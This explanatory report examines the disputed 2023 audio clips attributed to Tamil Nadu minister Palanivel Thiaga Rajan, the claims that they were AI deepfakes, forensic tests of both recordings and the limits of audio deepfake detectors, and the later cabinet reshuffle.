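# The Palanivel Thiaga Rajan audio clips of 2023 and the claim that they were AI-fabricated

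## The two recordings and the rival accounts of them

Two short audio recordings circulated on Indian social media in April 2023. In both, a man talks about the son and son-in-law of the chief minister of Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India. Political opponents said the man was Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister in the chief minister's government. Thiaga Rajan said the recordings were fabricated and pointed to AI tools that can imitate a face or voice. Outside forensic teams later disagreed about the first clip but agreed that the second was authentic.

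The dispute conflates three separate questions: whether the voice is Thiaga Rajan's, whether somebody edited the recordings, and whether the speaker's claims about other people are true. Even a genuine recording would not show that his colleagues had made the money, because the finance minister may have been guessing or repeating gossip. No evidence published with the clips establishes that they had.

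### The people and the "DMK Files"

The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) governed Tamil Nadu from 2021 to 2026. In 2023, its president, M. K. Stalin, was the state's chief minister, and his son Udhayanidhi Stalin, a film producer and actor, was sports minister. V. Sabareesan, the husband of Stalin's daughter Senthamarai, was a leading party strategist. Indian newspapers often call the Stalins the DMK's "first family".

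Thiaga Rajan, whom the press calls PTR, had run the party's online campaigning arm, the IT wing, from its creation in June 2017 until shortly after he became a minister. He was also a prominent critic of Narendra Modi's national government, particularly over how little say the states have in taxation. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was a weak opposition party in Tamil Nadu. Its state president was K. Annamalai, a former police officer who, according to DT Next, had left the party by August 2026.

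On 14 April, five days before the first clip appeared, Annamalai published what he called the "DMK Files", a 15-minute video with family trees and graphics. The Week's *TN BJP chief Annamalai releases Rs 1.34 lakh crore 'DMK files'* (2023) put the assets he attributed to DMK leaders at 1.34 lakh crore rupees (1.34 trillion rupees, or roughly 16 billion US dollars). Reports differed on the size of the allegation. ThePrint's *‘Bribes to Stalin, assets worth crores’* counted 13 leaders, while South First's *Annamalai releases ‘DMK Files’ as party calls it a joke* counted 27 and put the total at 2.24 lakh crore rupees. Annamalai also alleged that Stalin had taken a bribe of 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees) in 2011 over a contract for the Chennai metro.

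The DMK called the video a joke, denied the allegations and sent legal notices demanding an apology and damages of up to 500 crore. The rail company said the contract had followed a fair process, as NDTV's *Tamil Nadu Minister In A Spot* reported. Udhayanidhi called the claims about him "far from truth" in his own notice, sent on 19 April, the day the first clip surfaced.

### Ways of faking a voice

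A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Audio deepfakes usually use voice cloning, which produces speech in a particular person's voice. DW's *Audio deepfakes much noise about one thing* describes the two common methods. Text-to-speech software uses sample recordings of the target to read a written text in the target's voice. Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording of another speaker to the target's.

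Splicing, an older method that needs no AI, joins pieces of genuine recorded speech so that the speaker seems to say something new. In an earlier Indian case, ahead of a general election, a Facebook user played what he said was a phone call in which the BJP's president agreed that "we need a war". According to Reuters' *Despite being exposed, fake news thrives on social media*, the fact-checkers at BOOM found that the audio came from older political interviews, but the post drew more than 2.5 million views before Facebook removed it. A human impressionist can also fake a speaker's voice without AI.

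People who call a clip spliced and people who call it cloned agree that it is false, but only a spliced clip contains the real person's voice.

Neither clip came with a record of its provenance, meaning who made it, when, on what device and what happened to it afterwards. Such a record would help to settle whether the clips are genuine. If they are, the denials may be a case of the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist.

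### The first clip and the figure of 30,000 crore

South First's *PTR responds* (2023) says that Savukku Shankar, a YouTuber whom newspapers describe as a whistleblower, posted the first clip on 19 April. The Free Press Journal, however, called the origin unclear and named Shankar's account as one of several that had spread the audio. Annamalai then shared it with English and Tamil transcriptions, describing it as a conversation between the finance minister and a journalist he did not name.

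The clip lasts 26 seconds and the sound is poor. The fullest published transcript is in South First's *Audio clip, allegedly of TN finance minister PTR* (2023). In it the speaker says that Udhayanidhi and "Sabari" had "made more money in one year than their grandparents did in their lives" and that this was now "getting to be a problem", and wonders how to handle it and "how to not get caught". After a few broken phrases, the speaker says "Will say 30,000 crores".

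Those last words made the clip a national story, since 30,000 crore rupees was about 3.6 billion dollars, but they are also its least certain part. Swarajya, a magazine that covered the affair a week later, published a transcript with much the same opening, but it marked the passage after "get caught" as unclear and included no figure. The Free Press Journal's partial transcript also has no figure and trails off at "How to handle it". The 30,000 crore in that report comes from Annamalai's tweet, which said the two men "have accumulated ₹30,000 Crores in a year". South First printed the number as part of what the voice says, but the same article reported Annamalai's transcriptions, and it is not clear whether South First made out the words independently.

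The tweet then shaped how people quoted the recording. NDTV quoted the speaker as saying "Udhayanidhi and Sabareesan have accumulated 30,000 crore", which is close to Annamalai's summary but matches none of the transcripts. Shankar told South First that the minister had described "loot" of at least that amount. Within a week, a politician from the AIADMK, the state's other large party and a BJP ally, put the figure at 31,000 crore.

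According to some reports, the speaker also said that the two men gained their wealth illegally, but the transcripts contain no such phrase. The closest is "how to not get caught", which suggests wrongdoing of an unspecified kind.

### The second clip

Annamalai himself released the second clip on Twitter on 25 April, with the line "Listen to the DMK ecosystem crumbling from within". It lasts 56 seconds (some reports say 57) and is much clearer than the first. The longest transcript is in a report by the news agency ANI, carried by ThePrint. The speaker says he has favoured "one man one post" since he entered politics, and that he likes how the BJP separates those who look after the party from those who look after the people. He complains that where he is, the same people do both because it makes "money management" easier. After some gaps, he says that he watched this for eight months and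 decided it was "not a sustainable model". He talks of the "luxury" of resigning before things blow up, with a clear conscience that he had not given up the fight too early.

That transcript includes no sum of money. The Hindu pointed out that the speaker also never names the DMK, though "the CM's son and son-in-law" leaves little doubt about whom he means if the setting is Tamil Nadu. The Hindu's reporters listened repeatedly and heard cuts, but could not tell whether the pieces came from one conversation.

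The cuts affect the most damaging line. NDTV quoted the speaker as saying that the chief minister's son and son-in-law "take away a bulk of the spoils". In ANI's transcript, the speaker says "Where they take the bulk of the spoils" and then, after a gap, "The party which is CM's son and son-in-law". NDTV's version may well capture what the speaker meant, but it reorders and joins the two fragments, and a listener without the full recording cannot check what was cut between them.

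Thiaga Rajan had given up the leadership of his party's IT wing when he became a minister, and NDTV took the speaker to be alluding to that. The detail fits him in particular, but a forger who followed Tamil Nadu politics could also have known it.

### Thiaga Rajan's case for fabrication

Thiaga Rajan took three days to respond to the first clip. In a two-page statement on 22 April, which The News Minute (2023) printed in full, he attributed the delay to the state budget. He said he was presenting his four departments' spending requests to the assembly when the clip went online. This explains the delay, but it doesn't show where he was when the alleged conversation took place.

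Thiaga Rajan called the clip malicious and fabricated, and complained that newspapers were passing on third-hand information about an alleged conversation with an unknown person. He wrote that opponents who had failed to paint him as a villain now wanted to make him "a reluctant whistle-blower, a pseudo-martyr", and so divide him from Stalin, whom he credited with everything he had done in public life. He said he would take legal action only if the slander passed "the threshold of maximum tolerance", because a prosecution would take months and give the lie more publicity.

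The statement is less specific about AI than many reports of it. *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, Rest of World's 2023 investigation, quotes him as calling the recording "fabricated" and "machine-generated". In the statement, "machine-generated" appears in a forecast. He wrote that nobody should be surprised to see more "fabricated and/or machine-generated clips", because people could now create them with widely available tools. He described the clip itself as fabricated and "not authentic", which could mean splicing as well as cloning. The statement also does not contain the sentence "that is not my voice", although the news agency IANS, in Lokmat Times' *BJP delegation to meet TN Guv for independent audit* (2023), reported that he had said so.

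He did mention AI elsewhere that day, on Twitter. To answer anyone who thought it hard to fake "a 26-second low-quality clip", he cited a song with AI-generated vocals imitating the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, which had drawn some 16 million views. He advised, "NEVER trust an Audio clip without an attributable source."

By 26 April AI was central to his defence. He had said that the written statement would be his only one, but the day after the second clip he posted a video of nearly five minutes as its continuation. South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023) reports that he opened with examples of deepfake videos: three of the BJP politician Manoj Tiwari in which the face and hands moved identically while the lips and words differed, one in which the comedian Jordan Peele animated a clip of Barack Obama, and one of Donald Trump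 starting a children's story. If such videos were possible, he said, "imagine what all can be done with audio files".

In the video he also made his firmest denial yet. He "strongly and specifically" denied ever saying what was in the new clip to anyone, in person or by phone, and added that "nobody accepts ownership" of its source. He mocked the recording as "somebody telling nobody about some others" and blamed a "blackmail gang" that wanted to split the party. He praised Udhayanidhi and Sabareesan, said he had urged the party to make Udhayanidhi a minister, and asked why he would say anything negative about them.

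In the passages that reporters quoted, Thiaga Rajan spoke of "fabricated audios" and "advanced technologies" and used examples to imply that the clip was a deepfake. Headlines reported that he had called it one.

The examples show that someone could have faked a recording of him. South First reported that a basic deepfake then cost about 20 dollars and a high-quality one about 80, which almost anyone could afford. But the examples don't show that anyone did fake one, and they could just as easily have been used to cast doubt on a genuine recording. They were also mostly videos with altered lips, and making those is a different task from inventing a minute of rambling private talk. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a minister whose job depended on Stalin would have denied the words whether or not he had spoken them.

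### Who made the posted analysis

The only evidence about the first clip itself was a pair of images attached to the statement of 22 April. Thiaga Rajan called them examples of "publicly available technical analysis" but named no analyst, and others gave differing accounts of the analysis. Annamalai said that the DMK's IT wing had been pushing these "half-baked defences" on social media for two days before the minister adopted them. NDTV's *Fabricated Audio Clip* (2023) described the images as screenshots of a forensic analysis and reported Annamalai's objection that no independent agency had done it. The Federal (2023) attributed the analysis to "the forensic department", without saying which one, while Rest of World described it as Thiaga Rajan's own.

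The Federal's version is the hardest to accept, because an official laboratory's finding would have been Thiaga Rajan's best evidence and he never claimed to have one. Annamalai's version is plausible, since Thiaga Rajan had led the IT wing for years, but Annamalai offered no proof and had a strong motive to make the claim. The authorship remains unknown.

Accounts also differ on what the images showed. South First described them as an attempt to demonstrate that someone had spliced together snippets from different occasions. Rest of World reported that Thiaga Rajan cited distortions in the audio as evidence of a deepfake. The state's health minister, M. Subramanian, defended his colleague by saying that the clip "has edits in it". If the clip was spliced, the voice is Thiaga Rajan's and the question is what he originally said. He did not produce the source recordings for a splice, though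 he may not have had them if they were private. Distortion would be expected in either a bad fake or a phone recording made in a noisy room.

### The case for authenticity

Shankar answered the statement on the day it came out. "I stand by the audio tape I have released," he said, adding that he was ready to face any probe. He had earlier told South First that the conversation was not private and that the allegation was too serious to keep from the public. He also argued that if Stalin kept a minister who held such views, either the chief minister lacked the courage to discipline him or the views were true. This argument assumes that the recording is authentic, since a chief minister who believed the denial would also have kept Thiaga Rajan.

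Annamalai said that only DMK supporters would believe the technical defence. On 23 April he challenged Thiaga Rajan, who claimed the audio was fabricated, to "produce an audio clip with similar content but instead in my voice". He proposed submitting both clips to a court-monitored investigation, for which he would give a voice sample and expected Thiaga Rajan to do the same.

The challenge had little value as a test of the first clip, because a good imitation of Annamalai would have confirmed only that such fakes were possible, and a bad one could be blamed on the helpers' lack of skill. The offer of voice samples was more useful, since examiners need undisputed recordings of a speaker to compare with a disputed one. It also risked undermining Annamalai's own account. The DMK had already accused him, in January 2023, of releasing edited clips against it.

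Missing provenance weakens both accounts. When PolitiFact (2025) assessed a supposedly leaked recording of the US vice-president J. D. Vance, it counted against the clip the fact that those who shared it did not say how or where they had obtained it, but it also relied on an expert's analysis that pointed the same way. People who leak recordings often have good reason to hide, so an anonymous source is a reason to withhold belief but only weak evidence that a clip is fake. Without provenance, Annamalai could not show that the pieces he released were faithful to the conversation. Thiaga Rajan could name no forger and no original material.

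### The "BJP Files" audio

Soon after the second clip, DMK supporters began circulating their own recording, titled "BJP Files", in Annamalai's voice. Swarajya reported that he called it a "cut-copy-paste" job from a podcast with Smita Prakash of ANI. He posted a video that played the circulating audio and the podcast conversation one after the other.

Annamalai had the advantage that the source of the disputed clip was public, so listeners could compare the two. Thiaga Rajan's side had not managed a rebuttal of this kind. The episode also slightly weakened Annamalai's case, because by his own account somebody had made a misleading recording of a Tamil Nadu politician within days, without needing AI. When reporters first asked Udhayanidhi about the Thiaga Rajan clips, on 28 April, he replied that many audio files purportedly of Annamalai were also circulating, and asked whether they had questioned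 Annamalai about those.

### The request for a forensic audit

On 23 April a BJP delegation met R. N. Ravi, the Governor of Tamil Nadu, who is the state's constitutional head and separate from its elected government. NDTV's *Tamil Nadu BJP Leaders Meet Governor, Seek Probe Into Audio Clip Row* (2023) reported that they asked for an inquiry into the tape. Annamalai had said they would request an "independent forensic audit". The AIADMK's leader, Edappadi K. Palaniswami, asked India's home minister, Amit Shah, to look into the clips, and another AIADMK politician wanted the Central Bureau of Investigation, the national police agency, to examine them. The DMK declined to go to court itself. One of its leaders, T. K. S. Elangovan, told reporters that the matter was personal and that it was up to Thiaga Rajan to file a complaint.

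No audit appears to have followed. On 12 May, after Thiaga Rajan had lost the finance portfolio, Annamalai was still saying he would seek a court-monitored inquiry. According to South First's *Annamalai challenges MK Stalin to sue him over ‘audio leak’ of PTR* (2023), he also said that he had an hour-long tape and would give all of it to a court for forensic analysis. He said he had held back further parts so as not to make Thiaga Rajan a scapegoat. If the hour-long tape exists, the public had heard less than a minute and a half of it. The rest could show what was cut from the second clip, and perhaps whether the speaker ever gave a figure.

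A later case from another state shows what such an examination involves. In January 2026, in a case about disputed recordings said to be of a former chief minister of Manipur, the Supreme Court of India (2026) ordered that a 48-minute conversation and recordings known to be in his voice be sent to a national forensic university. It asked the examiners to determine separately whether anyone had edited the clips and whose voice was on them.

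## What the forensic tests found

With no official audit of the clips, the main technical evidence is the analyses of both recordings that Rest of World reporter Nilesh Christopher obtained from three forensic teams in 2023.

### Why the clips went abroad

*Nilesh Christopher*, One Young World's profile of the reporter, says he turned to foreign experts when "local institutions declined to assist". It doesn't name the institutions or give their reasons. The Supreme Court sent the Manipur recordings to a national forensic university, so India does have forensic audio expertise, but a reporter can't order such a test.

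The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force arranged the tests. WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit that works with video, had launched the Force in March 2023, a month before the clips surfaced. Journalists and fact-checkers submit suspicious files, experts analyse them, and WITNESS explains the results in plain language. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, says that the experts use independent judgment.

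The Force's manager, shirin anlen, said in GIJN's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* that the Force had about 40 experts in 15 teams. Its capacity was limited, so it favoured local newsrooms without detection tools over papers like The New York Times.

The Force often cannot give an answer. WITNESS reports that in 36% of its cases, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of similar material in the tools' training data. The split over the first clip was therefore not unusual.

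### The three verdicts

| Team | Test | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia (company) | Human listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence from the detector |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiaga Rajan's known speech | Matched at the start, then drifted | Matched throughout |
| Reality Defender (company) | Its own detectors and human experts | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

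DeepMedia gave Rest of World two reasons for accepting the second clip as authentic. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, said that text-to-speech software of the time would have difficulty producing the speaker's southern Indian accent so well, and the team found none of the flaws that voice-swapping software leaves. The first clip was too noisy to judge, so although DeepMedia thought the voice sounded like it might be AI-generated, it would not confirm or deny it.

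The Naples team, six researchers led by Luisa Verdoliva, took their reference audio from three speeches on YouTube, including one at the Oxford Union. The voice in the second clip stayed close to the reference throughout. In the first clip, it started close and then drifted away, which the team said could be due to noise. Splicing fake speech onto a genuine opening could produce the same pattern. The disputed figure of 30,000 crore comes at the end of the clip, so it matters when the drift began, but Rest of World did not report this.

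Reality Defender's verdict on the first clip, the only outside verdict in Thiaga Rajan's favour, was based partly on missing words. It said they were lost "as if the voice converter failed to grasp the right pronunciations", or perhaps because the software had dropped them to make the clip seem real. Missing words, like the distortions in the analysis that Thiaga Rajan had posted himself, are weak evidence because noise can also cause them.

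For the second clip, Reality Defender pointed to native pronunciation, changes of emotion, and broken sentences with filler words. These are good reasons to doubt that a computer read out a script. They are much weaker evidence against voice conversion, in which software makes one speaker sound like another, because a performer from Tamil Nadu could have supplied the hesitations, the emotion and much of the accent.

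### Searching for traces of synthesis

DeepMedia and Reality Defender both used their own detectors, whose workings are proprietary. Most such tools search for traces of synthesis. The developers start with thousands of recordings that they know to be real or fake. They convert each one into numbers, often as a spectrogram, which charts the strength of each frequency over time. A neural network then learns which patterns distinguish the fakes. It gives each new recording a score, and the developers choose the cut-off for calling a recording fake.

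The network's weakness is that it depends on the fakes used to train it. Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* using AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. Random guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 99.9% on the collection it was built for and 47.4% on recordings gathered from the internet.

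A detector of this kind might therefore miss a forgery made with unfamiliar software. Neither a human impressionist nor someone who cut and rejoined genuine speech would leave traces of synthesis. Harmless processing can also make a genuine recording look forged. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that one detector classified 82% of genuine recordings as fake after software had enhanced the speech.

### Measuring the distance from a known voice

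The Naples team instead tested whether the voice sounded like Thiaga Rajan's. Verdoliva and Pianese had co-written a 2022 paper describing a method of this kind.

The examiner first gathers recordings that are certainly of the person. A neural network turns each into an "embedding", a list of a few hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on real speakers so that recordings of the same person get similar lists. The examiner then does the same with the disputed recording and compares the results in one of two ways. Call the reference embeddings r₁ to rₙ and the disputed one x. The examiner can average the references,

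c = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n,

and measure how similar x is to c, or compare x with every reference and keep the closest match. If the similarity falls below a set threshold, the examiner labels the recording fake. The Naples team reported distance instead of similarity, so a clip that stayed "under the threshold" passed.

This method doesn't require earlier examples from the forger's software. On the internet recordings, the best version in the paper had an equal error rate of 15%, against 33% for the best trace-searching detector. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. But Pianese and colleagues found that performance fell significantly as background noise rose, which supports the Naples team's caution about the first clip.

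The reference recordings were public speeches, while the clips sound like private conversation. That difference would probably increase the measured distance even if the speaker were the same. This makes the second clip's steady match stronger evidence that the voice is Thiaga Rajan's, and the first clip's drift weaker evidence that it isn't. A good enough clone could still match, since it is made to resemble the target's voice.

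Neither method shows that the speech is unspliced, since each piece of a real conversation would still pass after being rearranged. The three verdicts of "authentic" therefore do not rule out the cuts that The Hindu's reporters heard in the second clip. The tests also do not show whether the speaker's claims about other people's money were true.

### What 87% confidence means

DeepMedia's 87% figure is its software's score for the second clip, not the probability that the clip is genuine. Developers can only find a detector's error rate by running it on many clips of known origin, and Rest of World's article includes no error rate for DeepMedia's tool.

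An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a detector passes 87% of genuine clips and wrongly passes 13% of fakes. Imagine 1,000 clips, of which 200 are genuine. The detector passes 174 of the genuine ones and 104 of the 800 fakes, so 174 of the 278 clips that pass are genuine, or about 63%. In general, if p is the probability that a clip is genuine before the test, the probability after a pass is

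0.87p / (0.87p + 0.13(1 − p)).

| Probability before the test | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 63% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | about 96% |

The probability that the clip is genuine is 87% only for someone who began undecided. A supporter of Thiaga Rajan and a supporter of Annamalai could both accept the test and still disagree because they began with different views, but the result should make both more confident that the clip is genuine.

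Three passes are stronger evidence than one, but it is hard to say how much stronger because the tests were not fully independent. The teams all examined the same file, with the same cuts and compression, and software that evaded one trace-searching detector might well evade another. If the tests had been fully independent, with these error rates, the clip that began at 20% would reach almost 99%. The Naples result probably adds the most to the other two because it draws on different evidence, Thiaga Rajan's known speech.

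### Noise, compression and unfamiliar speech

Later research suggests that real error rates can be considerably higher than those in the example. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on suspicious media that people had flagged online in 2024. Reality Defender was among the vendors, but the researchers kept individual scores anonymous. The best commercial audio detector was right 89% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the fakes. The detectors that they retrained on this material were about 7% less accurate for languages other than English, 8% less accurate with background noise and 18% less accurate with music.

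Political speech can be even harder for detectors to classify. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors using recordings from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The best one wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine recordings and passed about 25% of the fakes. At those error rates, a pass would raise the probability that a clip is genuine from 50% to only about 70%.

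The Brazilian study also tested small edits that change the meaning of a sentence, such as turning "15%" into "51%". Detectors had more trouble with partial edits than with fully synthetic speech. A forger could add a mention of a sum of money to a genuine recording with only this kind of edit, though there is no evidence that anyone did so here.

Both clips reached the public through social media, which usually compresses audio. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a recurring loss of accuracy in detectors trained on clean audio when recordings pass through phone networks or messaging apps. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a sharp fall even for otherwise robust systems.

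Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the Indian fact-checking group Factly, told Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, that existing detectors cannot conclusively show that a video clip under 10 seconds long is synthetic. The two recordings are longer than that, but if the second consists of several fragments, some of them may be shorter.

Human listeners also often misjudge whether a recording is real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 people to judge recordings in an online game. They recognised 71.2% of fakes, about the same as in a 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Self-rated technology experts did about four percentage points better than the rest. The participants were not forensic specialists, so the result doesn't measure the skill of DeepMedia's or Reality Defender's staff, but it is a reason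 to give little weight to DeepMedia's remark that the first clip sounded artificial.

WITNESS drew on its experience with the Force for a benchmark, which anlen and Wojciak set out in *TRIED* (2025). It asks whether a detection tool:

- copes with the poor-quality media that people actually share;
- explains its results and limits;
- is affordable and usable for those who need it;
- works fairly across languages and groups;
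- keeps up with new methods of forgery; and
- fits into a wider process of verification.

By these standards the 2023 tests were a mixed success. The teams gave reasons for their verdicts, and two of them acknowledged the noise. But they published no error rates for southern Indian English, and anlen and Wojciak report that fact-checkers find confidence scores like the bare figure of 87% hard to interpret. The benchmark also warns that a mix of real and manipulated voices can mislead a detector about the whole recording, and that it is harder to prove a lack of manipulation than to find manipulation. The second warning applies to the second clip, which the teams were trying to show had not been manipulated.

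### Could software have produced the accent?

Gupta's argument about the accent depends on what text-to-speech systems could do in 2023. DeepMedia published no experiment to support it, such as an attempt to clone Thiaga Rajan's voice with the best tools then available. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the company's expertise. It concerns English spoken with a southern Indian accent, so evidence about synthetic Tamil is only indirectly relevant.

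*Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024) reported at least three pieces of disinformation with cloned voices shortly before Delhi voted in the 2024 general election. One was a supposedly leaked phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported that WITNESS had used DeepMedia's detectors on the call and found significant signs of AI manipulation throughout. So within about a year of the Tamil Nadu clips, it was practical to fake a leak involving an Indian politician, and DeepMedia's tools could detect at least one such fake.

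By 2025, ordinary commercial software could produce Indian-accented English. In *IndieFake Dataset*, Kumar, Verma and More (2025) built a collection of real and fake speech, using English recordings of Indian speakers, including politicians, from YouTube and voices cloned with services such as ElevenLabs and Play.ht. They then tested five detectors trained on a standard international collection. Accuracy ranged from about 39% to 57%. Because 55% of the test clips were fake, labelling every clip "fake" would have been more accurate than four of the five detectors. They did not test whether people who knew the speakers would have believed the clones.

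Tamil has been harder for speech synthesis software. *PSP* (Menta, 2026) measured how often synthetic speech loses retroflex consonants, which speakers make by curling the tongue back. The average loss was about 1% in Hindi, 40% in Telugu and 68% in Tamil. But genuine Tamil recordings also scored badly, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing systems. The test sets also had only ten sentences per language.

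Commercial systems nonetheless now offer several Tamil voices. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), Anand, Sankar and colleagues had more than 1,900 native speakers compare seven systems in ten Indian languages, including Tamil, with some sentences that mixed in English. The study used standard voices, not clones, and did not compare them with human speech. Cloning has also advanced. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that in tests covering Hindi and other languages, listeners preferred that system's clones to those from an ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time.

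Detectors have also improved, at least on known fakes. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports three misses among 282,312 synthetic Tamil clips. The test contained no genuine speech, so a detector that labelled every clip fake would have missed none.

None of this disproves what Gupta said about 2023, but if the second clip surfaced today, its accent would be a much weaker sign of authenticity. The stronger evidence for that clip is the steady match that the Naples team found and the absence of known voice-swapping flaws. The three tests make it likely that the second clip contains Thiaga Rajan's real voice, but they do not settle whether the first clip is authentic.

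### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be the original file, as the recording device saved it. Editing, uploading or re-recording a clip removes information. The original could show the date and format of the recording, and examiners could look for breaks in the background sound without allowing for social media compression. With the device itself, they could check whether the file was still stored on it and make test recordings to compare its microphone's characteristics with those in the clip.

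If Annamalai's hour-long tape is an unedited original, examiners could align the published clips with it and find every omission or change of order, which the voice tests could not do. *A Cross-Verification Approach for Protecting World Leaders from Fake and Tampered Audio* (2020) describes software that makes this comparison frame by frame, given a trusted recording of the same speech. Several broadcasters might have such a recording of a public address, but the only copy of a private conversation may belong to the person who leaked it. Examiners would therefore first have to test the long tape for edits.

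WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* notes that India has required permanent identifying data in AI-generated content since February 2026. Such a rule would not have shown whether the clips were genuine, because a forger can ignore it and an unlabelled phone recording could still be fake.

Annamalai described the first clip as a conversation with a journalist. The journalist could provide information that no file contains, including whether the conversation took place, when and where, and what question prompted the remarks. The journalist might have an interest in the outcome, so the account would be most credible if it matched the original recording and Thiaga Rajan's known movements that day.

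## The cabinet reshuffle and the Supreme Court petition

Stalin publicly backed the denial by his finance minister, Thiaga Rajan, on 2 May 2023, then moved him to a less powerful ministry nine days later. No official body had examined the clips by then. Opponents treated the move as a confession, and one voter made the same argument in a petition to the Supreme Court.

### Stalin's endorsement

Stalin first commented on the clips a week after the second one came out, in *Ungalil Oruvan* ("One Among You"), a video programme in which he answers questions. He said that the finance minister had already explained the matter twice and that he did not want to publicise people who indulge in "cheap politics", according to South First's *‘Don’t want to give publicity to cheap politics’* (2023). South First called this an endorsement of the rebuttal. The endorsement was cautious, because in the reported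 remarks Stalin relied on his minister's explanation and did not say that he knew the clips were false or that anyone had checked them.

The party had argued over the matter at length before he spoke. Frontline, a magazine from The Hindu's publisher, reported that senior leaders met Stalin for several hours on 1 May. Friends of Thiaga Rajan had advised Stalin to keep him in the cabinet, and for a time he seemed likely to stay but lose finance to Thangam Thennarasu, the industries minister. Thiaga Rajan waited to see Stalin that day and got a meeting at his residence. Frontline then reported that the party had decided to keep him in his post.

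A civil servant told South First that senior ministers had warned Stalin against punishing Thiaga Rajan, because doing so might suggest that the BJP's allegations were true.

The settlement soon looked shaky. On 3 May the DMK's newspaper, Murasoli, listed Thiaga Rajan as a speaker at a party meeting in Madurai, his home city, on 7 May. The day before the meeting, it replaced his name with a state planning official's. People close to the minister said he was unwell, but South First's *DMK drops Tamil Nadu Finance Minister Palanivel Thiaga Rajan* (2023) reported that he visited a temple in another town that evening and attended several official functions the next day. A party functionary in Madurai took the change as a sign that relations had not improved.

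### The changes of 11 May

On 11 May Stalin moved Thiaga Rajan to information technology and digital services and gave finance to Thennarasu. The previous technology minister, Mano Thangaraj, went to dairy development, replacing S. M. Nasar, whom Stalin had dropped two days earlier. Stalin also brought T. R. B. Rajaa into the cabinet as industries minister and added Tamil language and culture to the duties of the information minister, M. P. Saminathan.

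Stalin said that day that he had made the changes for "administrative reasons", Deccan Herald reported. Thiaga Rajan thanked Stalin on Twitter and called his own two years as finance minister the most fulfilling of his life. He described information technology as the world's leading industry for investment and new jobs.

### Why Stalin moved him

Much of the press linked the move to the clips. In ThePrint's *‘Big demotion’ for PTR?*, the political analyst Sumanth C. Raman said he had expected the change, but not so soon, and that people would now connect it directly to the audio. The Week's *Shaken by PTR’s purported audio clips, Stalin rejigs cabinet* reported that observers saw the move as "an admission of guilt". DMK sources gave a more personal account in South First's *PTR loses finance portfolio, gets IT, in MK Stalin reshuffle exercise* (2023), saying that Stalin had wavered until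 the last minute but gave in to pressure from a few people closely related to him.

Palaniswami, who led the main rival party, the AIADMK, said Stalin had moved Thiaga Rajan instead of removing him because Stalin's family was afraid the minister would reveal details of looted money. Palaniswami offered no evidence for this. His account would explain why a minister who had supposedly insulted the chief minister's family stayed in the cabinet, but there are other possible reasons. Stalin may have believed Thiaga Rajan's denial, valued him as the party's best-known English-language critic of the BJP, or feared that sacking him would seem to confirm that the clips were genuine.

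The BJP's state vice-president, Narayanan Thirupathy, argued that Stalin had only two possible explanations for moving Thiaga Rajan. Either Thiaga Rajan had been incompetent, in which case Stalin should apologise for appointing him, or the clips were the reason, in which case people would believe that the family had amassed 30,000 crore rupees. But Stalin could have had other reasons, including disputes over policy, and even if the clips were the reason, the move would not be evidence of anyone's wealth. Annamalai also blamed the tapes for the change, but in DT Next's *Why portfolio change for "well-performing" PTR, Annamalai questions* he said that it would be unjustified if they were the only reason.

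A broader explanation appears in The Federal's *PTR loses finance portfolio* (2023). The Federal agreed that the move seemed to be a direct result of the leak, but argued that the reshuffle also responded to discontent with the government before the 2024 general election:

- Nasar lost his post after weeks of milk shortages, which he had denied.
- A representative of small businesses complained that the state budget had favoured large industries.
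- Teachers and government employees, many of them loyal DMK supporters, were angry about pensions. The head of a teachers' association said that Stalin had promised to abolish the contributory pension scheme, but Thiaga Rajan had told the assembly that this was not feasible.

Thiaga Rajan also had critics inside the government. Deccan Chronicle's *Cabinet reshuffle, PTR gets IT* reported that many ministers were unhappy with his reluctance to release money, and Deccan Herald said that senior colleagues had complained about him to Stalin. Party sources also told The Week of a feud in Madurai between him and P. Moorthy, the minister for commercial taxes.

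The same tight control of spending had earned him praise. Deccan Herald credited him with cutting the state's fiscal deficit by 30,000 crore rupees, which is also the figure disputed in the first clip. If he quoted that number in speeches, someone splicing a recording could have taken the words from one, but his side never produced such a speech.

Stalin gave a fuller explanation in February 2024, at a technology summit that Thiaga Rajan also addressed. He praised Thiaga Rajan's work in finance and said he had moved him because the information technology sector needed changes, according to The Week's *Changed PTR's portfolio as IT sector required changes TN CM MK Stalin* (2024). That is a reason for sending him to the technology ministry, but it does not explain why Stalin was willing to remove him from finance.

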